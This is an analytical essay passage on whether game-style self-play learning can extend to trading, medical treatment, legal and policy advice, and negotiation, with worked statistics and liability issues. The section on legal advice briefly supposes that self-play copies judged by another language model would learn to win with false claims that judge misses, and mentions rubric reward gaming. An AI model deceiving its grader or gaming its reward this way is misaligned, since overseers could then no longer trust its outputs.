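Financial markets resemble poker in that traders compete for money and hide what they know. Sokota and colleagues name markets and negotiation as settings with hidden information. They used Ataraxos's methods to build strong programs for Hanabi and for dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, so the methods aren't limited to two-player games. But they expect practical results only where people can build fast and accurate simulators.

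Nobody has a market simulator that accurately reproduces how other traders would react to a program's orders. Developers can test a trading program on recorded prices, but the record doesn't show those reactions. Copies of the program can trade with and react to one another, but they may learn habits that real traders don't share, as DORA learned habits in Diplomacy that human players didn't have.

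Recorded prices are also very noisy. Suppose a strategy earns an average of 5% a year, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Detecting that profit takes 7.85 × (10/5)², or about 31 years. Other traders would probably have adapted long before then. A learner can try thousands of strategies on the same record, but some will look profitable by chance. Out of 1,000 worthless strategies, about 25 would pass the same statistical standard.

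In trading, a partial shift is most likely in splitting large orders into small ones to reduce their effect on the price. Each order gives a result within minutes or hours. If a better method saves 0.01% of an order's value and the cost per order has a standard deviation of 0.2%, about 3,100 orders are enough to detect the saving. In negotiation, routine haggling over price is a better candidate than a complex deal because the outcome is a number and the parties need few shared customs.

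A long public record of profits from a program trained mainly in simulated markets would be strong evidence for a wider shift. But a firm with such a program would have good reason to hide it, so outsiders might not notice the shift. In negotiation, the evidence would be a program trained mostly with copies of itself that gets better deals from strangers, who then choose to deal with it again.

### Medical treatment

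An AI system learning to treat patients can't try bad treatments on them just to see what happens. Even acceptable experiments need many patients. If a new treatment cuts deaths from 10% to 9%, a trial would need about 13,500 patients in each group to detect the difference, because it has to estimate both death rates. At $10,000 per patient, the trial would cost $270 million.

Hospital records contain far more patients, but they can mislead a system that learns from them. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 40% to 30% among severely ill patients and from 5% to 4% among mildly ill ones. Doctors see 1,000 patients of each kind and give the drug to 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the mildly ill.

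| | Severe cases | Mild cases | Total deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 240 of 800 die | 8 of 200 die | 248 of 1,000 | 24.8% |
| Without the drug | 80 of 200 die | 40 of 800 die | 120 of 1,000 | 12.0% |

The drug helps both groups, yet patients who take it die about twice as often. A learner can correct for this if the records show how ill each patient was, but they often leave out some of what the doctor noticed.

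The shift in medicine depends on a safe way to find out what would have happened under a different treatment. A partial shift is most likely in repeated adjustments with quick, measurable effects, such as insulin doses for diabetes. A sensor can measure blood sugar every few minutes, and researchers can describe much of how blood sugar changes with equations. Hand-written limits on the dose would almost certainly remain.

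A policy trained in a simulator would have to beat standard care in several randomised trials to support a broader forecast. The trials should measure survival or serious complications, because better laboratory readings don't always mean healthier patients.

### Legal and policy advice

A lawsuit has two opposed sides, as chess does, so two copies of a program could argue a case against each other, but they would lack a reliable judge. Real lawsuits can take years, and many end in a settlement without a ruling. If another language model picked the winner, the copies would learn to persuade that model, including with false claims it fails to detect, and they would get better at this with more practice.

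Policy advice has even fewer results to learn from. A government that changes its pension rules can't run the same decade again under the old ones. People also disagree about what a good result is, so more data wouldn't settle every dispute over scoring.

One substitute for a verifier is a rubric, a list of criteria for marking an answer. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a talk abstract, contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and coding with limited progress on tasks whose results are hard to check or come late. It reports that adapting rubrics as the model's answers change works better than using fixed ones written by people, and reduces reward gaming. Scale AI sells training data and environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion. When a model advises a client, even a very good rubric measures only a marker's opinion of the advice and can't show whether following it helped the client.

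The main obstacle to self-play in law is the lack of a reliable way to grade a model's answers. A partial shift is most likely in tasks where the law works almost like a calculation, such as computing tax or checking whether someone qualifies for a benefit. A program can also check whether a quotation appears in the judgment a lawyer cites. There would be reason to expect a wider shift if a grader still agreed with later court decisions after a model had trained against it for a long time.

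### General models without practice in the domain

General language models can also replace hand-written systems without practising in the domain. They can already play some unfamiliar games, and they have been trained on a great deal of legal and medical text. If such a model replaces a hand-written legal program, its legal judgement comes mainly from human text, even if it learned to reason by practising mathematics. This is probably the most likely route in law and policy, where there is no good way to score the results of self-play.

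A general model may also be the cheapest option in other domains, because its training cost is spread over many uses, whereas a specialised program has to earn back the cost of its own self-play training. If the general model is nearly as good, few companies will pay for millions of extra trials.

Observers could then mistake the decline of hand-written systems for the success of self-play. Comparing the same general model before and after it practices in the domain would separate the two effects. Wei and colleagues made this comparison for software repair.

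General models can also do the engineering themselves. A model could write the rules of a trading program or the pruning rules of a chess engine and keep those that pass tests, much as AlphaEvolve does with algorithms. The resulting program would have readable rules, like a hand-engineered one, but no person would have written them.

### Law and liability

A system can be the strongest in its domain and still not be in use. Suppose 100 patients a year die under current treatment. A learned system would save 30 of them but cause 10 deaths that doctors would have prevented, so 80 would die instead of 100. The families of the 10 could sue, but nobody would pay the developer for the 30 saved. A company may then prefer the older system, or keep hand-written limits that make the new one less effective but easier to defend in court.

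Approval rules can also slow learning. If a regulator approves one fixed version of a medical program, the developer can't let it change with each new patient. In many countries, only licensed people may prescribe treatment or represent a client in court, so a program can advise them but not act alone, and it learns only from the advice they accept.

Practitioners' caution can be an obstacle even when there is no legal one. Goldie and colleagues write that it took a long time to persuade Google's chip designers to use AlphaChip's layouts, even after they had scored better than human ones on the company's measures. The designers were responsible for delivering a working chip, and the harm from a bad layout would have been much larger than the gain from a slightly better one.
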